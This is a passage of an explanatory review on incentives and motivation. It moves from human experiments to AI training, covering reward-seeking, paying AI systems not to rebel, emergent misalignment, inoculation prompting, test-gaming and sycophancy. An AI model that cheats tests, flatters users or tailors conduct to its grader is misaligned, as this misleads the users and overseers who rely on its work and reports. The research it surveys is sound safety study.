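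More generous people cut their gifts by more when there was a bonus. For every extra 100 francs someone gave in the plain game, their gift fell by another 47 francs in the bonus game. This could mean they had more warm glow to lose. Bénabou and Tirole's model does not predict that, because in it a person's reaction to a reward does not depend on how much she cares about the cause. But some of the pattern is probably chance, since people who happen to give a lot once tend to give less the next time, with or without a bonus. Lancker and colleagues report that the pattern held up in a further check.

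Wealthier villagers and those with some formal education reduced their gifts more. Poorer people may depend more on the clinic or school, so they may have had a practical reason to give that the bonus did not affect.

### Vaccination

People get vaccinated to protect themselves as well as others, and paying them to do it seems to work without much trouble. In *Monetary incentives increase COVID-19 vaccinations*, Pol Campos-Mercade, Armando Meier and colleagues (2021) reported a randomised trial with 8,286 people in Sweden, whose results they checked against official vaccination records. A payment of 200 kronor (about $24) raised the vaccination rate by 4.2 percentage points, from 71.6 percent. This means that about one in seven of those who would otherwise have stayed unvaccinated got vaccinated because of the payment.

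This rules out net crowding out in the trial, but the payment might still have done harm later. In *Financial incentives for vaccination do not have negative unintended consequences*, Florian Schneider, Campos-Mercade and colleagues (2023) looked at the Swedish participants' later vaccinations and asked them about morals, trust and the safety of vaccines. They found no harm, and their estimates were precise enough to reject even small negative effects. They also told some Americans about state payments for vaccination and again found no bad effects.

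The follow-up is more relevant to self-inference than most of the blood studies. Someone who took the first dose for 200 kronor has reason to think he did it for the money, so he should be less inclined to take the next dose without pay, but the Swedish participants were not. The finding also counts against inference from the offer, because people who saw the payment as a sign of danger should have trusted the vaccine less. But even the unpaid participants could explain their vaccination by concern for their own health, so they may have learned little from it about how much they cared for others.

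### When self-interest is already a plausible motive

Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2025), in *Why Incentives Don't Crowd Out Prosocial Motivation*, turn this last point into a general explanation. They call conduct "mixed-motive" when people do it both for themselves and for others. Giving to charity is good evidence of kindness, but paying the giver weakens that evidence. Vaccination never provides such clear evidence, even without payment, because people might be protecting themselves, so payment has no clear evidence to weaken. Kornhauser and colleagues therefore predicted that payment would not crowd out mixed-motive conduct, and their experiment supported the prediction.

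A small change to Bénabou and Tirole's model shows how this works. In the earlier example of charity volunteers, ρ was the share of the differences in people's hours that an observer should attribute to concern for the cause. Suppose the work also teaches a skill that is useful in paid jobs, and people differ in how much they want to learn it, with a standard deviation of σ_s. If this wish is independent of the other two motives,

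ρ = σ_a² / (σ_a² + σ_s² + y²σ_y²)

where σ_a measures how much people differ in concern for the cause, σ_y how much they differ in their taste for money, and y is the reward. As before, σ_a is 2, σ_y is 0.4 and the image weight is 14.6.

| Wish to learn the skill | ρ without pay | ρ at a reward of 5 | Hours lost through image | Hours gained from pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (σ_s = 0) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 7.3 | 5 |
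| Varies widely (σ_s = 4) | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 5 |

Payment reduces help in the first row and increases it in the second. It still worsens image a little in the second row, so the model predicts very slight partial crowding out. Kornhauser and colleagues, however, argue that payment does not further limit what people can signal.

If they are right, payments should do most harm where people have no selfish reason to act.

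| Conduct | Selfish reason without payment | What payment did |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting nuclear waste | None | Large net fall, in a survey |
| Collecting for charity | Little | Net fall at the smallest commission |
| Giving blood for the first time | Little | Net fall among women, unclear overall |
| Giving blood to the Red Cross | Little | Rise |
| Giving to one's village | Some | Fall, with doubts about its cause |
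| Answering test questions | Pride | Net fall at the smallest payment |
| Vaccination | Strong | Rise |

The first three rows and the last row fit the theory. The theory allows payment to damage image without reducing donations, so the Red Cross result is compatible with it but does not support it. The intelligence test fits less well, since anyone might answer questions well to feel clever. The discounted cinema tickets with a donation attached also fit less well, because buyers had an obvious selfish reason to buy them. Buyers could plausibly want to see the film and still fear seeming driven by low prices.

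Vaccination also differs from the other cases in ways unrelated to mixed motives. More than 70 percent of the unpaid Swedes got vaccinated, so payment may have strengthened the image motive by adding to the stigma of refusing. The payment was also larger than the few cents that backfired in Israel. A clearer test would vary only the selfish motive for the same conduct. For example, researchers could tell a random half of blood donors that their sample will get a useful health check, tell the other half nothing, and offer cash to half of each group. If Kornhauser and colleagues are right, the cash should weaken other motives less among donors who expect the check.

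### Motivated workers

Paying people who work for a cause also affects who takes the job. Erika Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, varied the earnings that applicants expected from a new job as a village health promoter in Uganda. Higher expected earnings attracted more applicants, but people thought the better-paid job did less for the community, and some of the most public-spirited didn't apply. Applicants drew conclusions about the job from the offer, before they had done any work from which they could infer their own motives.

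Employers can also try to change how much their workers care. Ghatak and Wahhaj (2025), in *Motivational investments and financial incentives*, model an employer who can pay a bonus for success and also spend money on motivation. One kind of spending, which they call inspiration, makes effort less burdensome for the worker. Another, guilt, makes the worker more uncomfortable about falling short of what the employer expects.

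Suppose a worker's effort e equals his chance of success and costs him 2e², and he gets a bonus b if he succeeds. He chooses e = b/4. If another job is worth 0.5 to him, the firm must offer a bonus of 2 to keep him, and he succeeds half the time. If the firm then inspires him, which reduces his cost to 1.125e², a bonus of 1.5 is enough to keep him, and he succeeds two-thirds of the time.

In this model, bonuses never crowd out motivation. The firm cut the bonus because an inspired worker enjoys the job more and needs less money to stay. An outsider comparing the firm before and after might still conclude that bonuses crowd out motivation, because effort was higher when the bonus was lower. If the firm uses guilt instead of inspiration, it must raise the bonus to keep the worker, because guilt makes the job less pleasant. But if he has no good alternative, the firm can use guilt to replace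 part of the bonus.

Ghatak and Wahhaj call bonuses and motivation "substitutes" when a firm uses less of one as it uses more of the other. Economists who study crowding out use the same word when a reward weakens another motive. Researchers who compare bonuses with morale in surveys of firms cannot tell which of the two is happening unless something other than the employer's own choice changed the bonus.

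### Four ways an incentive can change motives

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes survey fifty experiments and sort the causes of crowding out into four groups. People can infer something about whoever set the incentive, take it as a cue to what kind of behaviour suits the situation, or feel controlled by it. The incentive can also affect how they acquire lasting preferences.

Boston's firefighters illustrate the general problem. They had unlimited paid sick leave until December 2001, when the department set a limit of 15 days and deducted pay beyond it. Ten times as many firefighters called in sick that Christmas and New Year's Day as the year before, and the commissioner cancelled their holiday bonuses. In the following year, sick days rose from 6,432 to 13,431. The firefighters were apparently angry, and some may have taken the limit as an allowance to use up. Self-inference explains little here,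 because the firefighters had no payment for good conduct from which to infer their motives.

The second cause doesn't depend on what people think of the payer. In one experiment that Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe, fewer than a quarter of people cheated on a test in a bright room, but more than half did in a slightly darker one, although the light didn't affect whether anyone could catch them. An offer of money might likewise lead people to treat a civic duty as a business matter. This would explain why Swiss residents reacted to compensation but not to its amount. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes call an effect categorical if the mere presence of an incentive causes it, and marginal if it grows with the size of the incentive. The Israeli results look like a categorical loss that a large enough payment outweighs.

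None of the four causes is self-inference as Bem described it, although a person who learned from paid work that he cared less might acquire a lasting preference that way. Unlike self-inference, the second cause can affect people who refuse the offer, and its effect should fade once people stop mentioning money.

The self-inference view predicts that people will help others less after a reward for helping ends. The Red Cross and Swedish vaccination trials come closest to testing this, and neither found a lasting drop. A defender of the view can still say that regular blood donors already know themselves too well to learn much from one gift card. The strongest test would be with people who have helped others only a few times without pay and who then help for a reward large enough to explain why they did it.

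## How a training reward differs from a payment

The explanations so far all require a person who learns of a reward and reacts to it. A training reward, by contrast, is a score used in reinforcement learning. A computer system tries an action, a program or a person scores the result, and a learning algorithm uses the score to make high-scoring actions more likely. Chatbot developers use this method after the model, a large network of adjustable numbers called parameters, has learned to predict human writing.

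Rewards can make people less inclined to help. The models of human motivation give little reason to expect that rewarding a machine for helpful answers will likewise make it less helpful when nobody is scoring it, because nobody offers the machine its training reward.

### How the reward changes the system

The policy is the part of the system that chooses actions. *Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Latyshev and Panov, 2023) gives the standard description, in which the policy takes the current situation as input and outputs a probability for each possible action. For a chatbot, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text. After the policy acts, the training algorithm uses the reward to work out how to change the policy. The reward is not one of the policy's inputs.

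In the basic policy-gradient method, each parameter changes after an action by

learning rate × (reward − baseline) × gradient of the log-probability of the action taken

The gradient is how fast the logarithm of the action's probability rises as the parameter increases, so it gives the direction that makes the action more likely. The baseline is usually the average reward in similar situations, and the learning rate sets the size of each step. If the baseline is 0.6, training makes an answer with a reward of 1 more likely, because 1 − 0.6 is positive, and an answer with a reward of 0 less likely.

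The system need not observe the score or the update. Software can compute the score once the answer is finished, change the parameters and start the next task. In the preschool experiment, only the children who knew about the certificate beforehand lost interest. Nothing in the update corresponds to this knowledge. If two identical systems are given the same text, produce the same answer and get the same score, their parameters change in the same way, whether or not anyone had decided on the reward in advance.

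### What the human models require

| Condition | Which accounts need it | In basic policy-gradient training |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the offer before acting | Self-inference, self-image, informed principal | Unnecessary and often absent |
| Uncertainty about one's own motives | Self-inference, self-image | May hold, but does not enter the update |
| Memory of the act and the reward | Self-inference, self-image | No separate record of the reward |
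| A stake in one's self-image | Self-image | Absent unless the developer rewards it |
| A payer who knows more | Informed principal | Holds, but the system does not see the payer's choice |

The most important difference is that a training reward involves no offer. Without an offer, the girl who draws cannot attribute her drawing to a certificate, and the pupil cannot guess his teacher's opinion from a bonus. Developers do sometimes tell a system in its instructions that they will score its work, and a language model may react to that statement as people in its training text would. But it would be reacting to the statement, which developers can leave out while keeping the reward.

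Bénabou and Tirole's self-image model is also hard to apply to training because it requires a volunteer to remember later both what he did and that he was paid. Training leaves a trace of the act in the parameters, but the trace does not show what the reward was. With no baseline, a reward of 2 at a learning rate of 0.5 has the same effect as a reward of 1 at a learning rate of 1, so even a system that could read its own parameters could not work out how large the reward had been.

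A neural network could easily be uncertain about its own motives, since what it says about itself may not match its parameters. But the training update does not depend on the network's beliefs about itself, and it includes nothing like the self-image terms in Bénabou and Tirole's equations. Human raters may give higher scores to answers that sound kind, which gives the network something like a stake in other people's opinion. However, raters do not discount a kind answer because it earns a reward, as observers discount a volunteer's kindness when the volunteer is paid.

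The informed-principal model comes closest to describing training. A developer knows more about the task than an untrained system does, and may well add rewards where the system performs worst, just as the teacher offers bonuses to weaker pupils. An outsider who compared heavily rewarded behaviours with others might therefore conclude that the rewards had done harm. But the system is given only its task, so it cannot infer anything discouraging from the developer's choice to add rewards.

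This argument is weaker against the autonomy view, which does not require an inference. The policy-gradient update contains no need for self-determination that a reward could frustrate. But monkeys also explored less when rewarded, and nobody knows exactly why. Showing that trained machines are immune to crowding out therefore requires examining how rewards change their parameters, as well as ruling out the inferences that people make.

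### A toy example with two weights

The following toy example does not describe any real system. A machine either helps with a task or does not, and its chance of helping is

1 / (1 + e^−(w₁ + w₂g))

where w₁ is the weight it gives to the task being helpful, w₂ is the weight it gives to the presence of a grader, and g is 1 if a grader is present and 0 if not. The weights start at 1 and 0, so the machine helps 73 percent of the time and takes no notice of graders. The learning rate is 1, each helpful act earns a reward of 1, and there is no baseline.

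With this formula, the gradient for each active weight is 1 minus the chance of helping. The first rewarded act in front of a grader therefore adds 0.27 to both weights.

| Training so far | w₁ | w₂ | Chance of helping, grader present | Chance of helping, grader absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| One rewarded act, grader present | 1.27 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Two rewarded acts, grader present | 1.45 | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
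| Two rewarded acts, no grader present | 1.49 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

If the weights count as motives in a loose sense, the reward has strengthened the machine's motive to help for its own sake and created a second motive, to help when a grader is present. The machine now helps more often without a grader than it did before training. It helps more often still when a grader is present, but that difference comes from the second motive and doesn't show that the first has weakened.

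The grader's presence does slow the growth of the first weight, which reaches 1.45 instead of 1.49. Psychologists who study animal learning call a similar effect overshadowing. An animal that gets food after a light and a tone together usually learns less about the light than one that gets food after the light alone. The standard explanation is that animals learn only from food they did not already expect, so the two signals compete for a limited amount of learning. In the toy example, the weights compete because each act adds less to them as the chance of helping approaches 1. The overjustification effect is different because the child loses an interest she already had, whereas the first weight only grows more slowly.

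The example can produce a real loss if the algorithm also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, as many do to keep weights from growing too large. Suppose each step removes a fifth of each weight, and training continues until the weights settle on average. If the grader is never present, w₁ ends at 0.99, almost where it began. If the grader is always present, helping depends on both weights and w₁ ends at 0.75, so the machine helps only 68 percent of the time once the grader has gone. This is crowding out without any inference by the machine.

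A rate of a fifth is very high, and was chosen to make the loss easy to see. At a rate of a twentieth, w₁ rises to 1.30 with the grader and 2.04 without it, so the grader's presence only makes the gain smaller. Language model developers also often penalise a system for moving away from its starting state. A penalty that pulled each weight back towards its starting value would keep w₁ from falling below 1.

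The effect of ending the rewards depends on whether training ends too. If developers fix the parameters before releasing the system, an unrewarded act doesn't change them. If training continues without a baseline, a reward of zero doesn't change them either, because the update is multiplied by the reward. But suppose the baseline has risen to 1 and stays there. After the two rewarded acts in the table, one unrewarded act with no grader present would cut w₁ from 1.45 to 1.26, and two more would cut it to 0.77. This resembles the disappointment that Esteves-Sorenson and Broce found in people who had come to expect pay, except that the "expectation" is a number in the training software. If the baseline instead tracked the average of recent rewards, it would soon fall, and w₁ would fall more slowly.

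### Whether trained systems want the reward

Self-inference also depends on the reward being a plausible reason for the act. A child who draws for a certificate is at least partly right to conclude that the certificate was her reason. Many writers on AI safety once assumed that reward would motivate machines in a similar way, and that a sufficiently capable system trained by reinforcement would want reward above all. Alex Turner disputed this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an essay that researchers still argue about.

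Turner proposed replacing the word "reward", which suggests pleasure, with "cognition-updater". In his example, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, and each press strengthens whatever processing led the robot to tidy up. Later the robot learns that the button causes these changes. Turner saw no reason why it should seize the button, since training has strengthened its tendency to deal with rubbish, not to seek button presses. A clever robot that cared about tidiness would avoid pressing the button, because the change might make it care less about tidiness.

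He called a system a reward optimiser only if it reliably prefers the reward to the finished task when it can have only one of them. High scores in training do not show that a system is a reward optimiser, because finishing the task normally brings the reward during training. He pointed out that evolution selected people for passing on their genes without making that their main aim.

If Turner is right, a trained machine that concluded "I did it for the reward" would usually be mistaken, so applying the human explanation to it would start from a false description. But his case rests on thought experiments, and they don't rule out that a system might acquire some concern for reward. If a robot happens to think about the button while tidying, for example, the press may strengthen that thought too. Turner accepted that some people care about pleasure for its own sake, and expected that intelligent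 machines might have similar but weaker values.

The argument also depends on the algorithm. A note that Turner added in 2023 limits it to policy-gradient methods in which the system does not plan with a model of its surroundings. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted to an online forum, cites the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. For example, some systems predict the reward from each option and pick the highest. Such a system uses the reward in making its choice, so it meets the first of the conditions in a way, but it does not need to explain its choice to itself afterwards. If the developer adds a further reward for an option, the option's predicted total rises by that amount, which is the separability that economists assumed in people before they took crowding out seriously.

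Turner has since withdrawn his argument that training could not strengthen thoughts about rewards because a system would know nothing of them early in training. Language models have read about rewards before reinforcement learning begins. In the toy example, this would mean starting w₂ above zero. If w₂ started at 1, the first rewarded act in front of a grader would add 0.12 to w₁ instead of 0.27.

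He still doubts that ordinary training will produce a system that mainly pursues its reward signal. He also distinguishes such a system from one that exploits a badly specified task, for example by writing a program that contains the expected test answers instead of computing them. Such cheating earns reward, but it does not show that the system is pursuing reward. Experiments are needed to find out whether language models do.

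### "Intrinsic reward" in machine learning

Engineers have also borrowed the term "intrinsic motivation". Latyshev and Panov take their definition from self-determination theory, but in machines they describe an intrinsic reward, a number that the training software computes in addition to the reward for the task, mainly to make the system explore. The shared term is therefore a weak reason to look for crowding out in these systems.

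One common method gives the system a model that predicts what will happen next, and rewards it when the prediction is wrong:

intrinsic reward = difference between the predicted and the actual next state

A robot rewarded for prediction errors in a maze would get more reward in unfamiliar corridors, where it predicts badly, than in familiar ones. Other methods reward it for reaching places where several predictive models disagree, or for finding information that changes its model a lot.

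Intrinsic motivation in people is what remains when nobody is offering a reward, but in these machines it is one more training reward and goes into the same kind of update. Engineers often add it to the task reward, and Latyshev and Panov warn that this biases the system's solution of the original task. Suppose the exit from the maze is worth 1 and each unfamiliar corridor earns a bonus of 0.2. If the robot has time either to leave or to explore six corridors, exploring earns 1.2 and it never leaves. An engineer could fix this by raising the reward for the exit to 2. The robot would then explore less, but only because leaving would earn more than exploring, and removing the extra reward and retraining the robot would restore the old preference.

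Exploration may also decline without a task reward. As the robot learns the maze, its predictions improve and the bonus shrinks. Someone who added a task reward in the middle of training and then saw less exploration could easily mistake the effect of familiarity for an overjustification effect. Comparing the robot with one that never received the task reward would show whether the reward contributed to the decline.

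An engineer could also keep the rewards separate. Some of the systems that Latyshev and Panov review have a separate exploration policy, which learns only from the intrinsic reward and gathers experience for the policy that does the task. A change in the task reward does not enter the update for the exploration policy.

### Payments promised to AI systems

Developers can also promise something to a system in words, which is much closer to paying a person. In *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs*, Lukas Finnveden (2025) argues that developers should be open to compensating AI systems that do not share their goals. *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, an article in the publication Transformer, notes that chatbots already draft emails without getting anything extra. The proposed deals are for things that a system with other goals might do only in return for something.

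The most detailed proposal, *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) from the research organisation Forethought, recommends training systems to prefer a small, likely payment to a large, unlikely gain, and then paying them to cooperate. Suppose a system's satisfaction from a wealth of w dollars is 1 − e^(−0.01w), which can never exceed 1. Suppose it also estimates a 50 percent chance that a rebellion against its developers would succeed, and a 51 percent chance that they would keep a promise to pay it. An offer of about $394 is then enough to make it cooperate, however much it would gain by rebelling.

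Such an offer meets several conditions that a training reward does not. The system knows about the payment before it acts and could keep a written record of the deal. The payer is also better informed, since developers control almost everything the system sees. A system might therefore reason like the pupil who was offered a bonus, and conclude that developers who pay it not to rebel must think it dangerous. The proposal does not discuss crowding out. It treats payments to a system that already shares its developers' aims as nearly free, because the system would probably spend the money on things they value. But crowding out is the greatest risk for such a system, because a payment can only weaken a wish to help that already exists.

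In Payment-Augmented Reinforcement Learning, one of Forethought's training methods, developers keep the training reward the same but also pay the system an amount that depends on that reward, and they let the system observe each payment. With one choice of scale and no previous wealth, Forethought's formula gives about $29 for a reward of 0.5 and $69 for a reward of 1. In training, a guaranteed reward of 0.5 is worth the same as an even chance of 1 or nothing, so the system learns to value a guaranteed $29 as much as an even chance of $69 or nothing. The system can see the payment, just as it can see the grader in the toy example, so its conduct may come to depend partly on being paid.

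A training reward would also be more like a payment if a system wanted the reward for itself. Alex Mallen (2026), in *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, suggests giving such a system almost the full reward for every task unless it is caught undermining its developers. The developers would use that reward to compute a change in the system's parameters, but need not apply the change to the version in use. Mallen hopes that a system assured of its reward would focus more on being genuinely helpful. If the system's main motive is already to be helpful, he would drop any bonus for good work, so that the quality of the work no longer depended on how well developers could check it.

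This resembles the flat two dollars that Deci gave students for taking part, which did not reduce their interest in the puzzles. But Mallen also sees a risk that a system with little left to earn would try less hard, perhaps because it has picked up laziness from human writing. That would mean the reward had been sustaining its effort, and its other motives were too weak to do so alone.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) provides some evidence on whether promises affect language models at all. The study first had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving people of different nationalities, to find out which they preferred. The models then wrote essays, grant summaries, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition, whose sponsor would fund a stated outcome if their entry won. Other models judged the entries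 without knowing which outcome had been promised.

Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of their comparisons with entries written for a less preferred one, a result indistinguishable from chance. Adding a plea to try hard raised the share of wins to 76.8 percent, so the models could do better and the judges could detect the improvement. More attractive outcomes did not help either, even compared with a competition that offered nothing. It would be odd for an equal loss of other motives to cancel out the incentive at every size of offer, though this is possible in principle.

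*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that both extrinsic and intrinsic encouragement raised the motivation that models reported, though these reports are only the models' descriptions of themselves. Neither this study nor Zhou and Ackerman's paid a model. In the latter, the sponsor gave the money to causes, so the result doesn't show how a system would treat a payment it could spend as it liked.

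## Do language models infer their motives from their training?

A system in training is not offered its rewards, so it has no reason to wonder why someone would offer them. But language models differ less clearly from people than a robot in a maze does. They learn from human writing, in which people constantly explain what they do by what they get for it. They can also describe themselves, and some write about how a grader will probably score their work. Such a model might pick up from its training some view of why it behaves as it does.

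A model's view of its own motives could crowd out a motive only if it took outside reasons into account, as a child does when promised a certificate, and if it affected what the model did later. Experiments show that training can change how a model describes itself, but researchers disagree about whether those two conditions are met.

### Self-descriptions that nobody taught

In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can describe a habit that nobody has described to it. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model further on 500 multiple-choice questions with answers, such as a choice between a guaranteed $50 and an even chance of $100. In one version the answer was always the riskier option, and in the other it was always the safer one. The examples avoided words such as "risk". The researchers then asked each model to describe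 its attitude to risk in one word.

| Training | Answers |
|---|---|
| Risky choices | Bold 54%, aggressive 23%, reckless 20%, others 3% |
| Safe choices | Cautious 100% |
| No fine-tuning | Balanced 34%, cautious 29%, calculated 11%, others 26% |

The models answered without any record of their choices in context and without writing out any reasoning first. Meta's Llama 3.1 gave similar results.

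The model's self-description resembles that of Bem's man, who observes his eating habits and concludes that he likes brown bread. But fine-tuning may simply have changed the parameters that produce both the model's choices and its description, without any such inference. Some of the results suggest this, because the model trained on risky choices also tended to call "my friend Lucy" risk-seeking, though less strongly. Training had apparently made "risky" a more likely answer about anyone. When the researchers added examples in which other named people made ordinary choices, the model almost entirely stopped calling other people risk-seeking, including people who were not in the examples, but still described itself as bold. So a model can learn a description that applies only to itself, but it may need examples that set it apart from others.

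The experiment involved no rewards, and it doesn't show whether a model's description of itself affects its behavior. Testing that would require changing what the model says about itself without directly changing its choices, much as Pittman, Cooper and Smith gave their players false readings of their own interest.

### Instructions to misbehave

If researchers fine-tune a model to write insecure code for users who did not ask for it, the model may also lie, praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. One possible explanation is that the model has inferred from its training that it is malicious, since only a malicious assistant would hand over such code without a warning. In the original experiments, the wider misbehaviour did not appear when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a good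 reason, such as teaching a class, even though the code was the same. This looks very much like discounting, because the request was a sufficient reason for writing the code.

Inoculation prompting applies this observation. Developers who must train on flawed examples add an instruction to produce the flaw, then leave that instruction out when people use the model. Two teams working at the same time published the technique in October 2025 under the same title.

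In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tested a harmless case by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on maths answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model kept both habits in other conversations. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, still often in capitals. In another test, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. Without an added instruction, the model then spoke Spanish about 60 percent of the time. Adding the Spanish instruction to the Spanish half made the model reliably speak French.

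Tan and colleagues then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three sets of training examples that cause emergent misalignment. One set showed only odd tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. In all three cases, the instruction greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour, but the models kept the narrow habit shown in the examples.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, asked whether a model could still learn something useful from examples that contained a bad habit. They also compared how well each instruction worked as an inoculation with how strongly it produced the habit before any fine-tuning.

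| Task | Bad habit in the examples | Effect of suitable instructions | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Passing only the test on view | Less cheating, more correct programs | 0.57 |
| Scoring restaurant reviews | Higher scores whenever a review mentions ambiance | Much better accuracy | 0.90 |
| Finding common divisors | Agreeing with the user's answer | Less agreement with wrong answers, usually slightly worse maths | 0.57 |
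| Replying to Reddit posts | Insults | Less harassment, slightly more persuasive replies | 0.69 |

In the coding task, two of the four instructions left the model writing correct programs more often than before fine-tuning, even though every training example showed cheating. Instructions unrelated to the habit, such as "Do not write any code in C#", worked much worse. Wording also mattered a good deal, as "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced agreement with wrong answers far more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

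### Discounting or conditional learning

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction to be evil works by "explaining away" the malice in a model's training examples. On this reading, inoculation is a form of discounting, because the instruction accounts for the evil answers and the model's general character need not change to explain them.

Both teams also give a more mechanical explanation, which doesn't require the model to have any view of its own character. A model that already misbehaves when told to needs to change little to reproduce the bad examples, so training changes its general behaviour less. The two-weight machine from the earlier toy example can illustrate this, with one weight governing misbehaviour in general and the other governing its response to an instruction. Without an instruction, the machine misbehaves 5 percent of the time (a general weight of −3). Each training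 example of misbehaviour raises every active weight by 1 minus the machine's current chance of misbehaving.

| Instruction during training | Weight on the instruction at first | Misbehaviour without the instruction, after five examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66% |
| One that has no effect at first | 0 | 38% |
| One that already produces misbehaviour 88% of the time | 5 | 7% |

The machine in the last row has only two numbers and no opinion of itself, so it can't have excused its bad conduct, even though its behavior looks that way. In the middle row, the instruction has no effect at first, but after five examples the machine misbehaves 88 percent of the time with the instruction and 38 percent without it. It has learned to misbehave more often when the instruction is present. This is conditional learning, the main alternative to the discounting interpretation.

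The real experiments fit the table fairly well, with some exceptions. Stronger instructions usually inoculate better, and irrelevant ones work badly or not at all. But Wichers and colleagues found that the instructions they tried on the coding model inoculated it even though none had made it cheat before fine-tuning. They attribute this to the model's poor grasp of instructions, which explains why it did not cheat but not why the instructions worked.

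If the instruction works as an excuse, the model should behave well when a later prompt offers no excuse. If it works as a cue, anything that resembles the instruction may bring the behaviour back, regardless of its meaning.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this on inoculated models and found that resemblance mattered a lot. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on examples that give it the persona of Adolf Hitler, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31 percent of the time. The inoculated models almost never did so without an instruction, but did so nearly every time with the training instruction. Many also did so when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which forbids the behavior rather than excusing it. The results varied widely between training runs, and a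 differently worded inoculation held up much better.

Misbehavior under the training instruction is poor evidence for either reading, because "You are a malicious, evil assistant" asks any model to misbehave. Responses to harmless prompts are better evidence. Models trained on insecure code under the evil instruction also misbehaved when told to be "maximally truth-seeking", while the original model and a model trained on secure code did not. The models trained on insecure code for teaching were also less well behaved than they had seemed. With a prompt that resembled the classroom requests, the GPT-4.1 version gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time, though the GPT-4o version hardly ever did.

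Conditional learning also occurs when nothing excuses the behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes containing poison. When a user later complained of being bored on a road trip, the model never gave a misaligned answer. When the user was bored on a fishing trip, it gave one 8.7 percent of the time. The poisoned recipes had fish in common, but fish do not explain why anyone would poison a recipe.

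Two more papers support the same conclusion. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) put an invented marker in the training instructions and found that misbehaviour often returned even when a later instruction negated the phrase containing the marker, though the strength of the effect varied between runs. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared a model's internal activity patterns as it read different prompts. Prompts that brought back more of the suppressed behaviour produced patterns closer to those of the training instruction. This second result is slightly weaker evidence because the patterns reflect a prompt's meaning as well as its wording.

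Some evidence still supports the discounting reading. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false answers it had written itself under the instruction, prompts with a harmless or opposite meaning no longer triggered misbehaviour. The exact instruction still triggered it about 12 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for a model trained on another model's answers. Including written reasoning in the training examples also helped. Both changes make the experiment more like how companies train their models, so the crudest cues may matter less in practice. But a mechanical account explains this too, since a model has little to learn from answers it would have given anyway.

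*Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy*, a paper from a 2026 machine learning conference, repeated the common-divisor task with a new set of problems that was harder to pass by shortcuts. Inoculation reduced agreement with users' false answers by up to 55.3 percentage points, but the models properly corrected the user less than 0.6 percent of the time. Instead they refused, gave no usable answer, or seemed to disagree while keeping the user's mistake. A model that attributes its flattery to an instruction may therefore not become an honest assistant when the instruction is removed. A defender of the discounting reading can reasonably reply that discounting only stops a model from learning to flatter and does not teach it to correct people. If so, a fall in one kind of bad behaviour is little evidence of what has replaced it.

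On balance, conditional learning explains more of these results than discounting does, and with fewer assumptions. A model could also do some discounting, but experiments that measure only behaviour will have trouble detecting it.

### If training prompts promised payment for honesty

The argument also applies to good behavior. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on honest answers, with a promise of $100 for honesty in every training prompt. On the discounting reading, the money explains the honesty, so the model does not treat honesty as part of its character. On the conditional reading, the model learns to be honest when someone mentions payment. Either way, when nobody mentions money, it should be less honest than a copy trained on the same answers without the promise.

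Inoculation seems to work on harmless behaviour too, such as speaking Spanish. But Tan, Wichers, Dubiński and their colleagues used instructions and descriptions, not promises of payment, and none of them tried to inoculate a model against honesty, so the prediction is an extrapolation from their results.

The effect might well be small. Instructions inoculate best when they already produce the behaviour, and Zhou and Ackerman found that promising models an outcome they preferred did not make them work any better. If promising a model $100 doesn't make it more honest before training, then training still has to produce nearly all of the honesty. Simply telling the model to be honest would probably inoculate better than offering it money.

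Like overshadowing in animals, inoculation slows new learning but doesn't necessarily remove an existing habit. Suppose a model is honest 70 percent of the time before fine-tuning. Training it without a promise of payment might raise this to 90 percent, while training it with one might raise it to only 75 percent when tested with no money on offer. The model promised payment would then be 15 points less honest than the other, but still more honest than before fine-tuning. Conditional learning alone gives no reason to expect honesty to fall below 70 percent, but self-inference does if the model concludes that it is the sort of assistant that has to be paid.

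### Beliefs about the grader

Self-inference would be more plausible if models acted to earn their training reward. Turner argued that they usually do not. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, have since found that one model did come to adjust its behaviour considerably according to what it believed its grader wanted.

The difficulty is that a model that wants to please its grader and one that wants to help will behave alike whenever the grader rewards helpfulness. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by giving models false beliefs. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks in which the grader preferred one style of code and users or OpenAI's leadership preferred another. A second copy read documents with the preferences swapped. If f is one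 of the styles, the measure is

share of f when the grader prefers f − share of f when the grader prefers the alternative

and a positive result means that the model sides with the grader. The documents described only what each party wanted, never how AI systems behaved, so the models had no example to copy.

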